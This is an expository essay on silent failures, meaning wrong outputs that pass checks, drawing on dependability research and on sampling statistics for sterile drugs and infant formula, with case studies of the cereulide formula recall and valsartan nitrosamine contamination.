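# Failures that corrupt outputs silently instead of stopping the system

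## What makes a failure silent

In a silent failure, a system delivers wrong output without reporting an error, raising an alarm or stopping. Suppose a program adds up the day's sales for a chain of twelve shops every night, reading one file per shop. One evening, the connection at one shop drops and its file never arrives. If the program is written to stop when a file is missing, it shows an error message and the manager knows there is no total. If it is written to count the missing figure as zero, and each shop sells about 4,000 dollars a day, it prints a total near 44,000 dollars instead of 48,000, in the usual format. Sales also fall that far on rainy weekdays, so nobody questions the total.

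Common tools can supply the zero automatically. According to *Working with missing data*, part of the manual for pandas, a widely used Python library for data analysis, a sum treats missing values and empty data as zero. The sum of an empty column is therefore 0, which looks like a valid result. This default is convenient for an analyst who knows about the gaps in the data, but the shop manager doesn't know about them.

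### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a *failure* as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the known or presumed cause of an error. In the shop program, the fault is the line of code that replaces a missing figure with zero. It can lie dormant for years, until one night a file does not arrive. The fault then produces an error, the zero in the program's memory. The failure occurs when the wrong total reaches the manager.

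Some errors never become failures. If the late file arrives before the program prints, and the program overwrites the zero with the real figure, the error disappears. A failure in one system can also be a fault in another. The dropped connection is a failure of the shop's network and an external fault for the program that computes the total. A manager who orders next month's stock based on that total passes the mistake on again.

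Avižienis and colleagues also sort failures by whether the system signals them. The mechanisms that check the service can raise a false alarm, or they can raise no alarm when the service has failed. The paper calls the second case an "unsignaled failure" and uses "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all. More recent work on AI systems uses "silent" for wrong output that passes as normal, and the word has that meaning from here on. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, calls a failure silent when the server returns the web's success code and passes every standard health check, although it has dropped part of a conversation or substituted a cheaper model.

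### Fail-stop behaviour and oracles

A component is *fail-stop* if it halts visibly when it fails, so that others know not to rely on it. The idea goes back to *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983), which described a processor that halts on any internal failure before the effects become visible. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) specified that other processors must also be able to detect that it has halted, and that part of its storage must survive so that they can take over its work. Schneider wrote that most real processors "are not even good approximations" of this.

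So engineers have to build the stopping in, and Schneider did this by comparing results. To withstand *k* failures, *k* + 1 processors run the same program, and 2*k* + 1 processors each keep a copy of the stored data. Whenever the program tries to store a result, the storage processors compare the *k* + 1 requests. If all of them match, the storage processors save the value. If one differs or is missing, the whole group halts. For *k* = 1, that takes two processors to run the program and three to hold the data, but two simultaneous failures can still let a wrong value through, and no finite amount of hardware removes that possibility. The scheme also assumes that the processors fail independently, so if two of them ran the shop program, both would produce 44,000 dollars and the storage processors would save it.

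The comparison lacks an *oracle*, meaning any source of the right answer against which someone can check an output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a rule *D* that accepts or rejects a piece of behaviour *a*, and compares it with an ideal oracle *G* that is always right. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is right, so that *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*). It is complete if it accepts everything that is right, so that *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*). A silent failure breaches soundness, because *D* accepts an output that *G* would reject. A false alarm breaches completeness. Test oracles cannot in general have both properties, and many cover only some of the possible outputs.

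Crashes are easy to catch because detecting them requires no knowledge of the right answer. Barr and colleagues call this kind of check an implicit oracle. Detecting a wrong number requires something to check it against, such as a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or a known relation between results. If none of these exists, a person has to judge the output.

### Gray failure

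Monitors in large computer systems can miss problems that harm users. Huang and colleagues called this *gray failure* in 2017. In the conference talk *Gray Failure*, Huang and Li (2024) attribute it to "differential observability", meaning that different parties reach different conclusions about whether a system is working. If neither the users nor the monitor detects a problem, the system is healthy or has a fault that has not shown yet. If both detect a problem, the system has crashed. If only the monitor detects one, the system's backups are compensating for the fault. If at least one user sees harm and the monitor detects no problem, the failure is gray.

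One case involves ZooKeeper, a service that helps the machines of a cluster coordinate under a single leader. A temporary network problem left the leader's request-handling code stuck. Its heartbeat, the regular signal that a machine is alive, ran separately and continued, and the standard query "ruok" still returned "imok". The cluster therefore never elected a new leader, and clients were left with one that could not do its work.

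Averages can also hide harm. *Gray failures*, an older AWS guide, describes three applications that wait an average of 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds for a service they share. The service's alarm goes off when the overall average passes 60 milliseconds. If the fastest application's average wait rises from 50 to 70 milliseconds, it waits 40% longer, but the overall average rises only to 59.66 and the alarm stays off.

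The blog post *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) disputes that differing views are the main problem and offers a simpler explanation, which is that the specification has a gap. It argues that if the designers had written down what "healthy" means, they would have noticed that their detectors did not test for it. This fits the ZooKeeper case well, since the query tested whether the leader could reply but not whether it could finish a request.

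*SilentProbe* (2026) also supports the objection. It tested web services from 27 vendors with deliberately altered requests. Excluding requests that the server corrected, silent failure occurred in 0 of 111 cases where a machine could check the relevant rule, and in 44 of 61 where the rule was stated only in prose. The requests went through a gateway that enforced the machine-readable rules, and every silent failure came from a vendor's handling of a request that had passed the gateway. Writing a rule down was not enough to prevent silent failure unless the rule was in a form that a machine could check.

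Still, I doubt that specification closes the gap completely, at least in a shared cloud.

 

Huang and Li argue that cloud operators cannot eliminate differing views, because many customers share the same machines and each component hides its inner workings from the others. The alarm at 60 milliseconds was a reasonable specification for the service as a whole, but it did not specify what each application needed.

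Gray failure is in one respect an easier problem than fully silent failure, because users notice its effects and can complain. A fully silent failure looks healthy to both the users and the monitor.

### Three conditions for silence

Three conditions together keep a fault in that corner:

- The wrong output has a valid form.
- The existing checks test only the form, or some property other than correctness.
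- Nothing downstream needs the right value at once.

The shop total meets all of these conditions. The program outputs a number, as expected, and passes the only check, which is whether it ran to the end. The manager files the printout until the end of the quarter.

Changing any one of these conditions would expose the fault. If the program kept the missing figure missing, as pandas does when it adds two columns item by item, the total would come out as "NaN", for "not a number", and the manager would see the problem immediately. If the total still looked normal, the program could catch the error by counting its files before printing and stopping when it found only eleven. An accountant could also catch it by comparing the total with the day's bank deposits, using the deposits as the oracle. Even with the same output and checks, the error would come to light if head office used the figures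 to pay commission the next morning, because staff at the missing shop would get nothing and phone before lunch. This last safeguard is the weakest because it depends on the error hurting someone who can complain, and staff who receive too much commission may not phone.

A check on a related property is easily mistaken for a check on correctness. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a language model that, while trying to repair a program, issued an editing command whose search pattern matched nothing in the file. The command changed nothing but returned exit code 0, the conventional signal of success. The code showed only that the command had run. The model then treated its original idea for the repair as wrong and switched to a worse one.

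*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) recounts an older case from MIT, where several local networks exchanged data through gateway computers. A checksum (a short number computed from the data) protected each packet on each hop between gateways, so application programmers assumed the network was reliable. Then one gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied within its memory. The checksums missed these errors because they protected data only between gateways. Over time, many source files of an operating system passed through the faulty gateway repeatedly. A source file with two characters swapped is still a text file, so the damage can go unnoticed until someone needs the affected line. The owners of the corrupted files had to compare them by hand with old listings.

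Saltzer and colleagues recommend checking at the ends of the transfer. The receiving computer reads the finished copy back from its own disk, recomputes the checksum and returns it to the sender, which compares it with the checksum of the original. This covers every step in between, including those nobody thought to worry about, but it can't reveal a mistake already in the original.

### Detection latency and exposure

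One swap in a million bytes sounds negligible. But a file of 50,000 bytes that passes through such a gateway twenty times has, on average, picked up one swap. The damage depends on how long a fault runs as well as on how often it strikes. *Detection latency* is the time between the first wrong output and the moment someone finds out, and it enters the arithmetic directly:

wrong outputs delivered = output per day × share affected × detection latency in days

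Suppose a system delivers 10,000 results a day. A fault that spoils 5% of them and that someone finds after an hour produces about 21 wrong results (10,000 × 0.05 × 1/24). A fault that spoils one result in 10,000 but goes unnoticed for a year produces 365 (10,000 × 0.0001 × 365). If each wrong result does the same harm, the second fault is much worse, even though it spoils results 500 times less often. Year-old mistakes are also usually harder to undo than hour-old ones.

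Rarity is only part of what makes a failure silent. If someone compares a random 1% of the results with a reliable oracle, each wrong result has a 1% chance of being inspected, so on average about 100 go out by the time one is caught, however common or rare the fault is. The common fault reaches that number in about five hours and the rare one in 100 days. The number of wrong results can grow without limit when no check tests the right property.

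Both the share affected and the latency are hard to measure. *FailureAtlas* points out that silent failures rarely show up in issue trackers and reliability statistics because most operators cannot notice them. Latencies have a similar bias. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) reports silences of 13 hours to 60 days for one agent system (an agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools), but this range leaves out every fault that is still running unnoticed.

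The same framework can apply to food plants, chips, robots and agents because each passes on output whose correctness the recipient cannot readily see, and each relies on checks that test something narrower than correctness. Avižienis and colleagues intended their definitions to cover systems ranging from single logic gates to computer networks with human operators, and the exposure formula works for anything countable.

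The comparison between silent failures and contamination is weakest for oracles, the means of checking whether an output is correct. A laboratory can detect a contaminant with an assay, a test for a particular substance that works the same way on every batch, but a wrong statement contains no foreign substance to test for. Someone who reads "the dose is 5 milligrams" and "the dose is 50 milligrams" has to check the prescription to tell which is false.

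## Why tests on a sample miss contaminated food and medicine

A microbiologist can check a vial for contamination by putting its contents into a nutrient medium and waiting some days to see whether anything grows. But the test uses up the vial, so a company that tested a whole batch this way would have nothing left to sell, as BioPharm International's *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing* (2022) points out. A *release test*, which a batch must pass before the maker may sell it, therefore covers only a small sample, and the maker infers the state of the rest. If a contaminated batch passes, the vials look normal and the records show a pass, so the first person who could notice the problem is a patient.

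### The chance of catching a bad batch

Suppose that a share *p* of the units in a large batch is contaminated, and that a laboratory tests *n* units picked at random. One unit is clean with probability 1 − *p*. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all *n* units are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In every other case the laboratory finds at least one contaminated unit:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

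In aseptic processing, makers sterilise a drug and its containers separately and then bring them together in a very clean room. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Sterile Drug Products Produced by Aseptic Processing* (2004) gives the example of a lot of 10,000 units, of which ten (0.1%) are contaminated. If the laboratory tests 20 units, the lot passes with probability 0.999²⁰, or about 98%.

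For a 95% chance of detection, the laboratory would need to test about 3,000 units, because setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999. That figure assumes a lot much larger than the sample. In a lot of only 10,000, about 2,600 units are enough, because each clean unit the laboratory removes raises the share of bad ones among the rest. The maker would still have to destroy about a quarter of the lot to have that chance of finding at least one of the ten bad units.

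Testing the same 20 units is much more likely to detect heavy contamination. If 10% of the lot is contaminated, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The US Pharmacopeia, the country's book of drug standards, gives a similar figure of "about nine times out of ten", as quoted by FDA.

If a small fraction *p* of the units in a lot is contaminated, a 95% chance of detecting the contamination requires testing about 3/*p* units, however large the lot is. The FDA expects a sterilisation process to leave at most a one-in-a-million chance that an item is still not sterile. Confirming this by testing the product would require about three million units per lot, so makers have to establish it by measuring the sterilisation process.

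The guidance is more than twenty years old, but FDA still lists it as final and names no replacement. It is not legally binding. FDA's *Sterile Drug Process Inspections* (2015), a manual for inspectors, describes it as the agency's current thinking and tells inspectors to base their findings on the underlying regulations. Those regulations require a laboratory test of every batch that a company sells as sterile.

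### Operating characteristic curves

Nobody knows *p*, the share of bad units in a lot, before the test. Statisticians therefore judge a sampling plan by its *operating characteristic curve*, which plots the probability that a lot passes against *p*. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows how to calculate the curve for a plan that tests 52 units and accepts the lot if no more than three are defective. The probability of passing is the sum of the binomial probabilities of finding zero to three defective units. It is 99.8% when 1% of the lot is defective, 74% at 5% and 22% at 10%.

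An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the worst acceptable lot and then drop straight to zero. Real curves slope, so the designer of a plan has to choose two risks: the producer's risk that a good lot fails, and the consumer's risk that a bad one passes. A sterility test tolerates no positives at all, which reduces the sum to its first term, (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a lot of 10,000 and a test of 20 units, the results are:

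| Share contaminated | Bad units in the lot | Chance that the lot passes | Bad units released, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 98% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 82% | 82 |
| 5% | 500 | 36% | 179 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 12% | 122 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1% | 23 |

The last column rises and then falls. Very clean lots contain few contaminated units, and very dirty lots rarely pass, so more contaminated units reach customers from the lots in between. NIST finds the same rise and fall for its 52-unit plan, assuming inspectors replace every defective unit in a rejected lot. The share of defective goods leaving the factory peaks at 3.7%, when 6% of incoming goods are defective.

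### Clumped contamination

The formula treats the tested units as independent draws. This holds however the contamination is arranged, as long as the laboratory picks units at random from the whole lot. It fails when the samples are neighbouring units, because contamination tends to occur in stretches. If a dirty valve spoils one continuous 1% of a production run, twenty cans picked at random from the run have an 18% chance of including a spoiled one. Twenty consecutive cans have only about a 1% chance, roughly the same as a single can, because they are nearly always either all clean or all spoiled.

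Spacing the samples evenly helps for the same reason. Twenty cans taken at equal intervals are 5% of the run apart, so a spoiled stretch that long cannot fit between them. Twenty cans picked at random would miss it 36% of the time. The FDA tells drug makers to take samples from the beginning, middle and end of a run, and also whenever someone has intervened on the line.

Powders raise a second difficulty, because bacteria in them can clump together. A batch of infant formula has no natural *p*, so people usually estimate the average number of bacteria per gram. Suppose the average is one cell in 100 grams and the laboratory tests 300 grams. If the cells are spread evenly, the sample contains three on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. If the same cells sit in tight clumps of 100, there is only one clump in every 10 kilograms, and the chance of hitting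 one falls to 3%, even though the average number of cells per gram is the same.

FDA says that a batch of formula that passes its sampling plan gives the maker 95% confidence of less than one cell of the bacterium *Cronobacter* per 100 grams. *The Roles of Epidemiologists, Laboratorians, and Public Health Agencies* criticises this claim for ignoring clumping. Early international risk assessments also assumed that the cells were spread evenly. Later work showed that this assumption was inadequate, according to the review *Cronobacter Species in the Built Food Production Environment*. A better model scatters clusters at random and lets the number of cells per cluster vary widely.

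Contamination can vary widely within a batch. For one recalled batch, *A simulation model to quantify the efficacy of dry cleaning interventions* (Daeschel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an average equivalent to one cell in 600 grams and a highest reading of about 560 cells in a single gram. The doctoral thesis *Distributions of microorganisms in foods and their impact on food safety* concludes that infrequent high doses mainly determine the probability of illness, which makes such clumps the most important contamination to find.

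Daeschel and colleagues also simulated how contamination from a small breach spreads through a milk powder line. They put 100 *Salmonella* cells on a patch of steel inside a filler pipe and ran 30 tonnes of powder past it, enough for 100,000 packs. In the median run, 72 packs were contaminated, the first ones off the line most heavily. A strict sampling plan for *Salmonella* requires 60 samples of 25 grams, or 1.5 kilograms in all. Random samples of that total weight would contain a cell in only about one run in 200, because the 30 tonnes hold at most 100 cells.

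### Simulating the tests on infant formula

*Cronobacter* survives for months or years in factories that make dry foods, and it can cause meningitis in newborns. Infections are rare, and *A Hazard Does Not Always Equate to a Risk* (Donaghy, Zwietering and Farber, 2025) cites an estimate of about 18 infant cases a year in the United States. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, recommends testing 30 samples of 10 grams from each batch of infant formula and rejecting the batch if any contains the bacterium.

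Kim, Stasiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation Evaluation of Power of Sampling Plans to Detect Cronobacter*, used a computer model to see what such plans would catch. They took two contamination profiles from published measurements. One came from a batch that its maker had recalled, with *Cronobacter* in 42% of the powder at a typical level of one cell in about 60 grams. The other came from a reference batch with no recall, where 1% was contaminated at about one cell in 250 grams. Then they applied four plans:

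| Samples | Grams per sample | Total grams | Chance of accepting the recalled batch | Chance of accepting the reference batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | under 1% | over 50% |
| 30 | 25 | 750 | under 1% | over 50% |
| 60 | 25 | 1,500 | under 1% | over 50% |
| 180 | 25 | 4,500 | under 1% | over 50% |

The chances are medians over the simulated runs. The largest plan tests fifteen times as much powder as the smallest, but it still accepts the reference batch more often than not. At one cell in 250 grams, a 25-gram sample from the contaminated part will usually contain no cells. The basic formula gives a lower chance of acceptance, 16% for 180 random samples when 1% of the powder is contaminated, because it assumes that any sample from the contaminated part will test positive.

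To separate the effect of the number of samples from that of their total weight, the researchers kept the weight at 300 grams and varied the number from one to 22,000, with the highest number representing a pinch from every finished package. In the model, 30 or more samples reliably detected the recalled batch. Sampling at regular intervals, or at random within successive portions of the run, worked at least as well as taking the same number of samples purely at random. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Infant formula safety checks can be improved with stratified sampling* explains that extra samples helped little past a certain point.

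These results may not hold for other contamination profiles. The hazard the plans caught came from a single recalled batch, which Daeschel and colleagues date to January 2007, and Stasiewicz endorsed existing guidance only for "the one hazard profile" available. The same plan could work less well at a plant where contamination comes in fewer, denser clumps.

Illness does not reliably expose what the tests missed either. Donaghy and colleagues note that investigators have found *Cronobacter* in opened cans of formula but often not in unopened cans from the same batch. The bacteria may have got in at home, since one survey they cite found *Cronobacter* in 36% of 263 American homes. The investigators may also have run into the same sampling problem as the factory. In such a case the detection latency may have no end, because nobody can establish that the batch was bad.

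### Whether the tests are worth doing

The most recent modelling suggests that testing finished products is still useful. *Microbiological assessment* (2026) by FSANZ, the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand, estimates what the Codex plans achieve over many lots whose contamination varies. For *Cronobacter*, testing 30 samples of 10 grams rejects 10% of lots and cuts the average concentration in the accepted powder by about half. These figures imply that the rejected lots held 57% of all the bacteria. The test misses most lightly contaminated lots but removes the worst ones, which pose most of the danger.

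FSANZ modelled several sampling plans for *Salmonella*. Testing five samples of 25 grams lowers the average concentration in accepted lots by 62%, and testing sixty samples lowers it by 93%. The sixty-sample plan also rejects 64% of lots, and no factory could stay in business at that rate. FSANZ had no local measurements, so it deliberately used pessimistic inputs. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing plans than for predicting results at any plant. FSANZ also warns that its models may not capture rare episodes of high contamination.

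A second reason to test is that factories make many batches, so a test that would probably miss a persistent fault in any one batch can still detect it eventually. If a fault contaminates 1% of the units in every batch, testing 20 units from one batch has only an 18% chance of finding a contaminated one, but over twelve batches the chance of at least one positive is 91%. At 0.1% contamination, the first positive comes after about 50 batches on average, which is about a year for a plant that fills one batch a week.

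Stasiewicz also sees product testing as a way to verify that the other safety measures are working, and says it has to be strong enough to catch a major failure. The food microbiologists' commission for which Donaghy and colleagues write applies this approach to infant cereals. It recommends testing 60 samples for *Salmonella* when checks during production suggest a problem, and allows fewer when they show that hygiene is under control.

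Testing a sample can help catch heavy contamination only if makers take positives seriously. A lot with 10% contamination is 44 times as likely to produce a positive as a lot with 0.1%, so a single positive may well mean that the lot is heavily contaminated. Passing a second test doesn't show that the first result was a laboratory error, because a lot with 1% contamination would pass 82% of the time. FDA therefore allows a new test only if conclusive evidence shows that the contamination happened in the laboratory. If the evidence is unclear, the maker should reject the lot.

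### What a pass means

According to the European Pharmacopoeia, as quoted by BioPharm International, a satisfactory sterility test shows only that no contaminating organism was found "in the sample examined in the conditions of the test". If 20 random units are all clean, the maker can say with 95% confidence that less than 14% of the lot is contaminated, because a lot with 14% of its units contaminated would fail this test 95% of the time. American Pharmaceutical Review's *How Much Sterility Assurance is Enough?* argues that the sterility test is a test for "safe enough". Even that description seems generous, because a lot with one in ten injections contaminated could pass, and nobody would call those injections safe enough.

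The 95% also means that a batch contaminated at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. *The Roles of Epidemiologists, Laboratorians, and Public Health Agencies* misreads it as leaving up to a 5% chance that a batch which tested negative is contaminated. That chance also depends on how many batches were contaminated to begin with. If one batch in 100 has 10% contamination and the rest are clean, a pass lowers the chance that a given batch is contaminated from 1% to 0.12%. If the contaminated batches have only 0.1% contamination, a pass lowers it from 1% to 0.98%. In the second case the maker learns almost nothing from the pass, and any confidence it has in the batch must come from its control of the production process.

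These figures assume that the test detects every contaminated unit sampled. If half of the contaminated units fail to show growth, the chance of catching a lot with 10% contamination drops from 88% to 64%. If the organism cannot grow in the medium, the chance is zero however many units are sampled. Formula that contains cereulide, a toxin that some bacteria leave behind, can pass every test for *Cronobacter* and *Salmonella*.

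## Contaminants no one was testing for

Even a laboratory that tested every gram of a batch would find only the contaminants it tested for, and no maker can test for everything. Makers test for hazards that have caused trouble before or that they expect from the ingredients and the process. Nobody was routinely testing for the bacterial toxin that contaminated infant formula or the probable carcinogen that contaminated blood pressure tablets. The toxin went undetected for about 13 months, and the carcinogen for more than six years.

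### One oil, many brands

Some strains of the common soil bacterium *Bacillus cereus* produce cereulide, a toxin that causes vomiting within about six hours. The illness usually passes within a day, but young infants can become dangerously dehydrated. The toxin withstands temperatures up to 121°C, according to the World Health Organization's notice *International food safety event* (2026), so neither pasteurisation nor boiling water makes contaminated formula safe.

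The toxin, cereulide, entered the formula in arachidonic acid oil. Arachidonic acid is a fatty acid in breast milk, and producers make it for formula by growing a fungus in tanks and extracting its oil. Food Safety News' *Infant formula contamination dates back to 2024* reports that Nestlé detected cereulide at its factory in Nunspeet, the Netherlands, in late November 2025. Nestlé began a recall on 10 December.

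ECDC and EFSA's *Multi-country foodborne event caused by cereulide in infant formula products* (2026), an assessment by the EU's agencies for disease control and food safety, traces the oil from a Chinese producer to a Swiss firm, which bought it, blended it into oil mixes and delivered them to several of Nestlé's plants. Other formula makers had bought the same producer's oil, mostly through different traders. By February 2026, eight companies, including Danone and Lactalis, had recalled products. Most companies avoided naming the producer, but the French firm Nutribio told the news agency AFP that its recall followed an alert from Cabio Biotech (AFP, *Cabio Biotech*, 2026). The affected products had reached 99 countries and territories.

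A parent who switched brands could therefore have bought the same toxin again. The companies ran separate factories and laboratories, but none of them tested for the toxin before releasing their products. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault defeats several checks.

The Swiss blender then tested all 65 batches of oil it had received from the producer between April 2023 and October 2025. The earliest contaminated deliveries dated from October 2024. Contamination persisted throughout 2025 and peaked in the July deliveries. It thus went undetected for about 13 months after the first contaminated delivery. According to AgFunderNews' *Infant formula cereulide recall*, Nestlé attributes the discovery to routine checks, but that does not explain why a year of earlier deliveries had passed.

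How the toxin got into the oil is still unclear. In January 2026 the European Commission asked the Chinese authorities for a root cause analysis and a list of the affected batches, but by mid-March WHO had received neither a root cause nor complete tracing. On 1 December 2026, *Listeria, cereulide and E. coli incidents detailed at EU event* (Whitworth, 2026) still traced the contamination only as far as Cabio's oil.

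### Why a test for the bacterium misses the toxin

The most detailed explanations come from industry experts who spoke anonymously to AgFunderNews. Their explanations are conjecture about this particular producer, but the general mechanism is well understood. Bacteria get into the process, multiply and release cereulide. Later steps break open the cells, and then heat kills the bacteria or filters remove them. The toxin survives the heat, is too small for the filters to catch, and dissolves in fat, so it stays with the oil. A laboratory that tries to grow bacteria from the finished oil finds none.

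A test for *B. cereus* can also come back positive when there is no cereulide, because most strains don't produce the toxin. In the terms Barr and colleagues use for test oracles, testing for the bacterium is neither sound nor complete as a way to detect the toxin.

The experts disagree about where the bacteria grew. One suspects the fermentation tank, because extraction is so hard on living cells. Another suspects the equipment used after fermentation, which at contract manufacturers may have previously handled rice syrup or other unrelated materials. The second expert also argues that the standard growth test on finished products should catch *B. cereus*, because its spores survive drying. The test can work on a product containing live spores, but not on oil from which the producer has already removed the bacteria.

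Formula makers had some reason not to look for cereulide. Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR, wrote in *Product recalls following the detection of cereulide in infant formula* (2026) that it knew of no earlier report of the toxin in infant formula in the scientific literature. Bacteria cannot multiply in dry powder, so the obvious danger was a prepared bottle left at room temperature for hours. EU law already set a hygiene criterion for *B. cereus* in formula. This reasoning accounted for toxin that forms after someone adds water, but not for toxin already in an ingredient.

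Measuring the toxin in finished formula is also difficult. In February 2026 EFSA set a safe dose for infants of 0.014 micrograms per kilogram of body weight in a day. Henderson (2026), in *EFSA Sets Safety Thresholds for Cereulide Toxin in Infant Formula*, explains how EFSA derived a concentration from it. A young infant may drink 260 millilitres per kilogram of body weight in a day, so the limit for prepared formula is:

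0.014 ÷ 0.26 = 0.054 micrograms per litre

This corresponds to a safe concentration of 0.43 micrograms per kilogram of powder. A toxin test that one of the experts described as highly sensitive can detect one part per billion, or 1 microgram per kilogram, so powder with twice the safe concentration would still pass. A 2013 Dutch assessment calculated a threshold of 1.8 micrograms per kilogram of food but did not consider infants separately.

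Testing the oil is much easier because the cereulide is more concentrated there. Prepared formula may contain as little as 15 milligrams of arachidonic acid per 100 millilitres, according to DairyReporter's *What is cereulide?* (2026), and commercial oils are roughly 40% arachidonic acid. At those proportions, a litre of formula contains less than half a gram of oil, so formula at the safety limit would have come from oil with about 140 micrograms of cereulide per kilogram, more than 300 times the concentration in the powder. One test of the oil also covers every batch of formula made from it.

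### Why illness gave no early warning

The first report of sick infants reached the European surveillance system on 19 December 2025, nine days after the recall began. Vomiting is common among infants in the European winter, when stomach viruses circulate, and most cases of cereulide poisoning are mild. ECDC and EFSA note that clinical laboratories do not routinely test stool for the toxin and that most European countries do not require doctors to report the illness. Cereulide poisoning does not spread through a household as a virus often does. This can help doctors tell the two apart, but a doctor who sees a single infant may not learn whether anyone else fell ill.

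WHO counted 144 cases in ten countries between 1 January and 25 February 2026. Only eight had laboratory confirmation, all in Belgium. The other 136 were infants with matching symptoms who had consumed recalled products, and some of them may have had a virus. WHO excluded another 221 suspected cases reported by Dutch parents and 32 reported by Danish parents because the reports did not meet its case definition. Some of the Danish infants had consumed batches outside the recall. News of a recall prompts parents to report ordinary illnesses too, so the number of reports is a poor measure of harm.

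Laboratory tests did not always show whether formula had made an infant ill. In Luxembourg, samples from three infants were negative, although the formula one of them had consumed contained the toxin. French authorities investigated the deaths of two infants who had consumed recalled formula and had found no link by February. Probably no one can now establish how many infants fell ill during 2025, before anyone was looking.

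### Nitrosamines in valsartan

Valsartan, a widely used drug for high blood pressure, had a similar problem that arose from the chemistry used to make it. In November 2011 the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai approved a new process for making the active ingredient. The aim was to increase yield and lower costs, according to the warning letter that FDA sent the company in November 2018.

The contaminant formed in three steps. The new process used the solvent dimethylformamide, which can break down into a small amount of dimethylamine. After the main reaction, workers added nitrite to destroy leftover azide, a toxic reagent. In acid, the nitrite became nitrous acid, which reacted with the dimethylamine to form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen:

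(CH₃)₂NH + HNO₂ → (CH₃)₂N–NO + H₂O

Each ingredient had a legitimate purpose, and nobody had added NDMA. FDA explained in August 2018 that manufacturers would not have tested for it because they did not expect it to form. The tablets contained the right amount of valsartan and met their specifications.

In June 2018, a customer tested the ingredient for leftover solvents using chromatography, which separates a sample into its components and records each as a peak on a chart. The customer saw an unexpected peak, and further analysis identified the impurity as NDMA. Recalls began in Europe and the United States the following month, more than six years after the process change.

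Chromatography can reveal a substance that nobody had in mind if it produces a visible peak and someone investigates it. FDA's letter criticised Huahai for failing to investigate such a substance on another occasion. Two batches of a valsartan intermediate had failed a test because of an unknown impurity, and the company reprocessed and released them without identifying the impurity.

Patients' health could not have revealed the contamination. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the affected valsartan every day for four years, there might be one additional cancer among them over their lifetimes. About one in three Americans develops cancer at some point, so roughly 2,700 of the 8,000 would develop it anyway.

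Regulators tested for the impurity and also asked how it could form. In 2019 the European Medicines Agency asked companies to review all their chemically synthesised medicines for nitrosamines, the chemical family that includes NDMA. FDA issued similar guidance in 2020. Companies were to assess the risk for each product, test those at risk with a sufficiently sensitive method, and change the process or formulation where necessary. FDA set the acceptable intake of NDMA at 96 nanograms a day. By then NDMA had also been found in ranitidine, a heartburn drug. The amount in ranitidine increases during storage, so a test on fresh tablets would underestimate how much a patient swallows.

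The response to cereulide has been narrower so far. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/459* (2026) requires arachidonic acid oil from China to have a certificate showing that tests found no more than 0.1 micrograms of cereulide per kilogram, and officials check half of all consignments. China ordered its formula makers to test for the toxin, according to Insurance Journal's *China Orders Cereulide Tests as Nestle, Danone Face Recalls* (2026). In November, EU member states endorsed permanent limits for infant foods, The Brussels Times' *New EU rules target dangerous toxin in infant formula amid safety fears* (2026) reports. These measures should catch a repeat of the same accident but not a different toxin in another ingredient.

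At a June 2026 meeting, international experts added cereulide and the bacteria that cause botulism to the priority hazards for powdered formula (Food Safety Magazine, *FAO/WHO Experts Recommend Updating Codex Powdered Infant Formula Guidance*, 2026). Both additions followed outbreaks or recalls within the previous year. The experts also called for stronger control of suppliers, which could catch problems that aren't on any hazard list.

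### Checks on the process

Besides release tests, food makers use *hazard analysis and critical control points* (HACCP). They list possible hazards, identify the steps where they can control each one, set limits for those steps and monitor them. At a heating step, the limit might be a minimum temperature and time. If the temperature drops too low, a sensor can alert the operator within seconds, before the food leaves the plant.

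Safety checks can miss a hazard that was left off the list. A heating step can stay within its limits and kill every bacterium while leaving the toxin cereulide intact. Fermentation sensors can also miss contamination. An expert told AgFunderNews that heavy contamination early in a run changes the oxygen level, acidity or yield, which operators would notice. If a few bacteria arrive late, when the fungus already dominates the tank, the readings may stay normal.

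Makers of sterile drugs test their filling lines with a *media fill*. Workers run the line as usual but fill the containers with a nutrient medium instead of the drug, then wait at least 14 days to see whether anything grows. These units won't be sold, so the maker can examine all of them. If none of 10,000 units shows growth, the maker can say with 95% confidence that the line contaminates less than 0.03% of units under those conditions. A release test that finds no growth in 20 units shows only that the contamination rate is below 14%, at the same confidence level.

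However, a media fill does not directly test the batches that patients receive. FDA recommends one at least every six months for each line, so a fault that starts the day after a successful run could persist for half a year before the next one. Workers may also take more care when they know it is a test. The medium can reveal living organisms that grow in it, but not toxins or chemical impurities.

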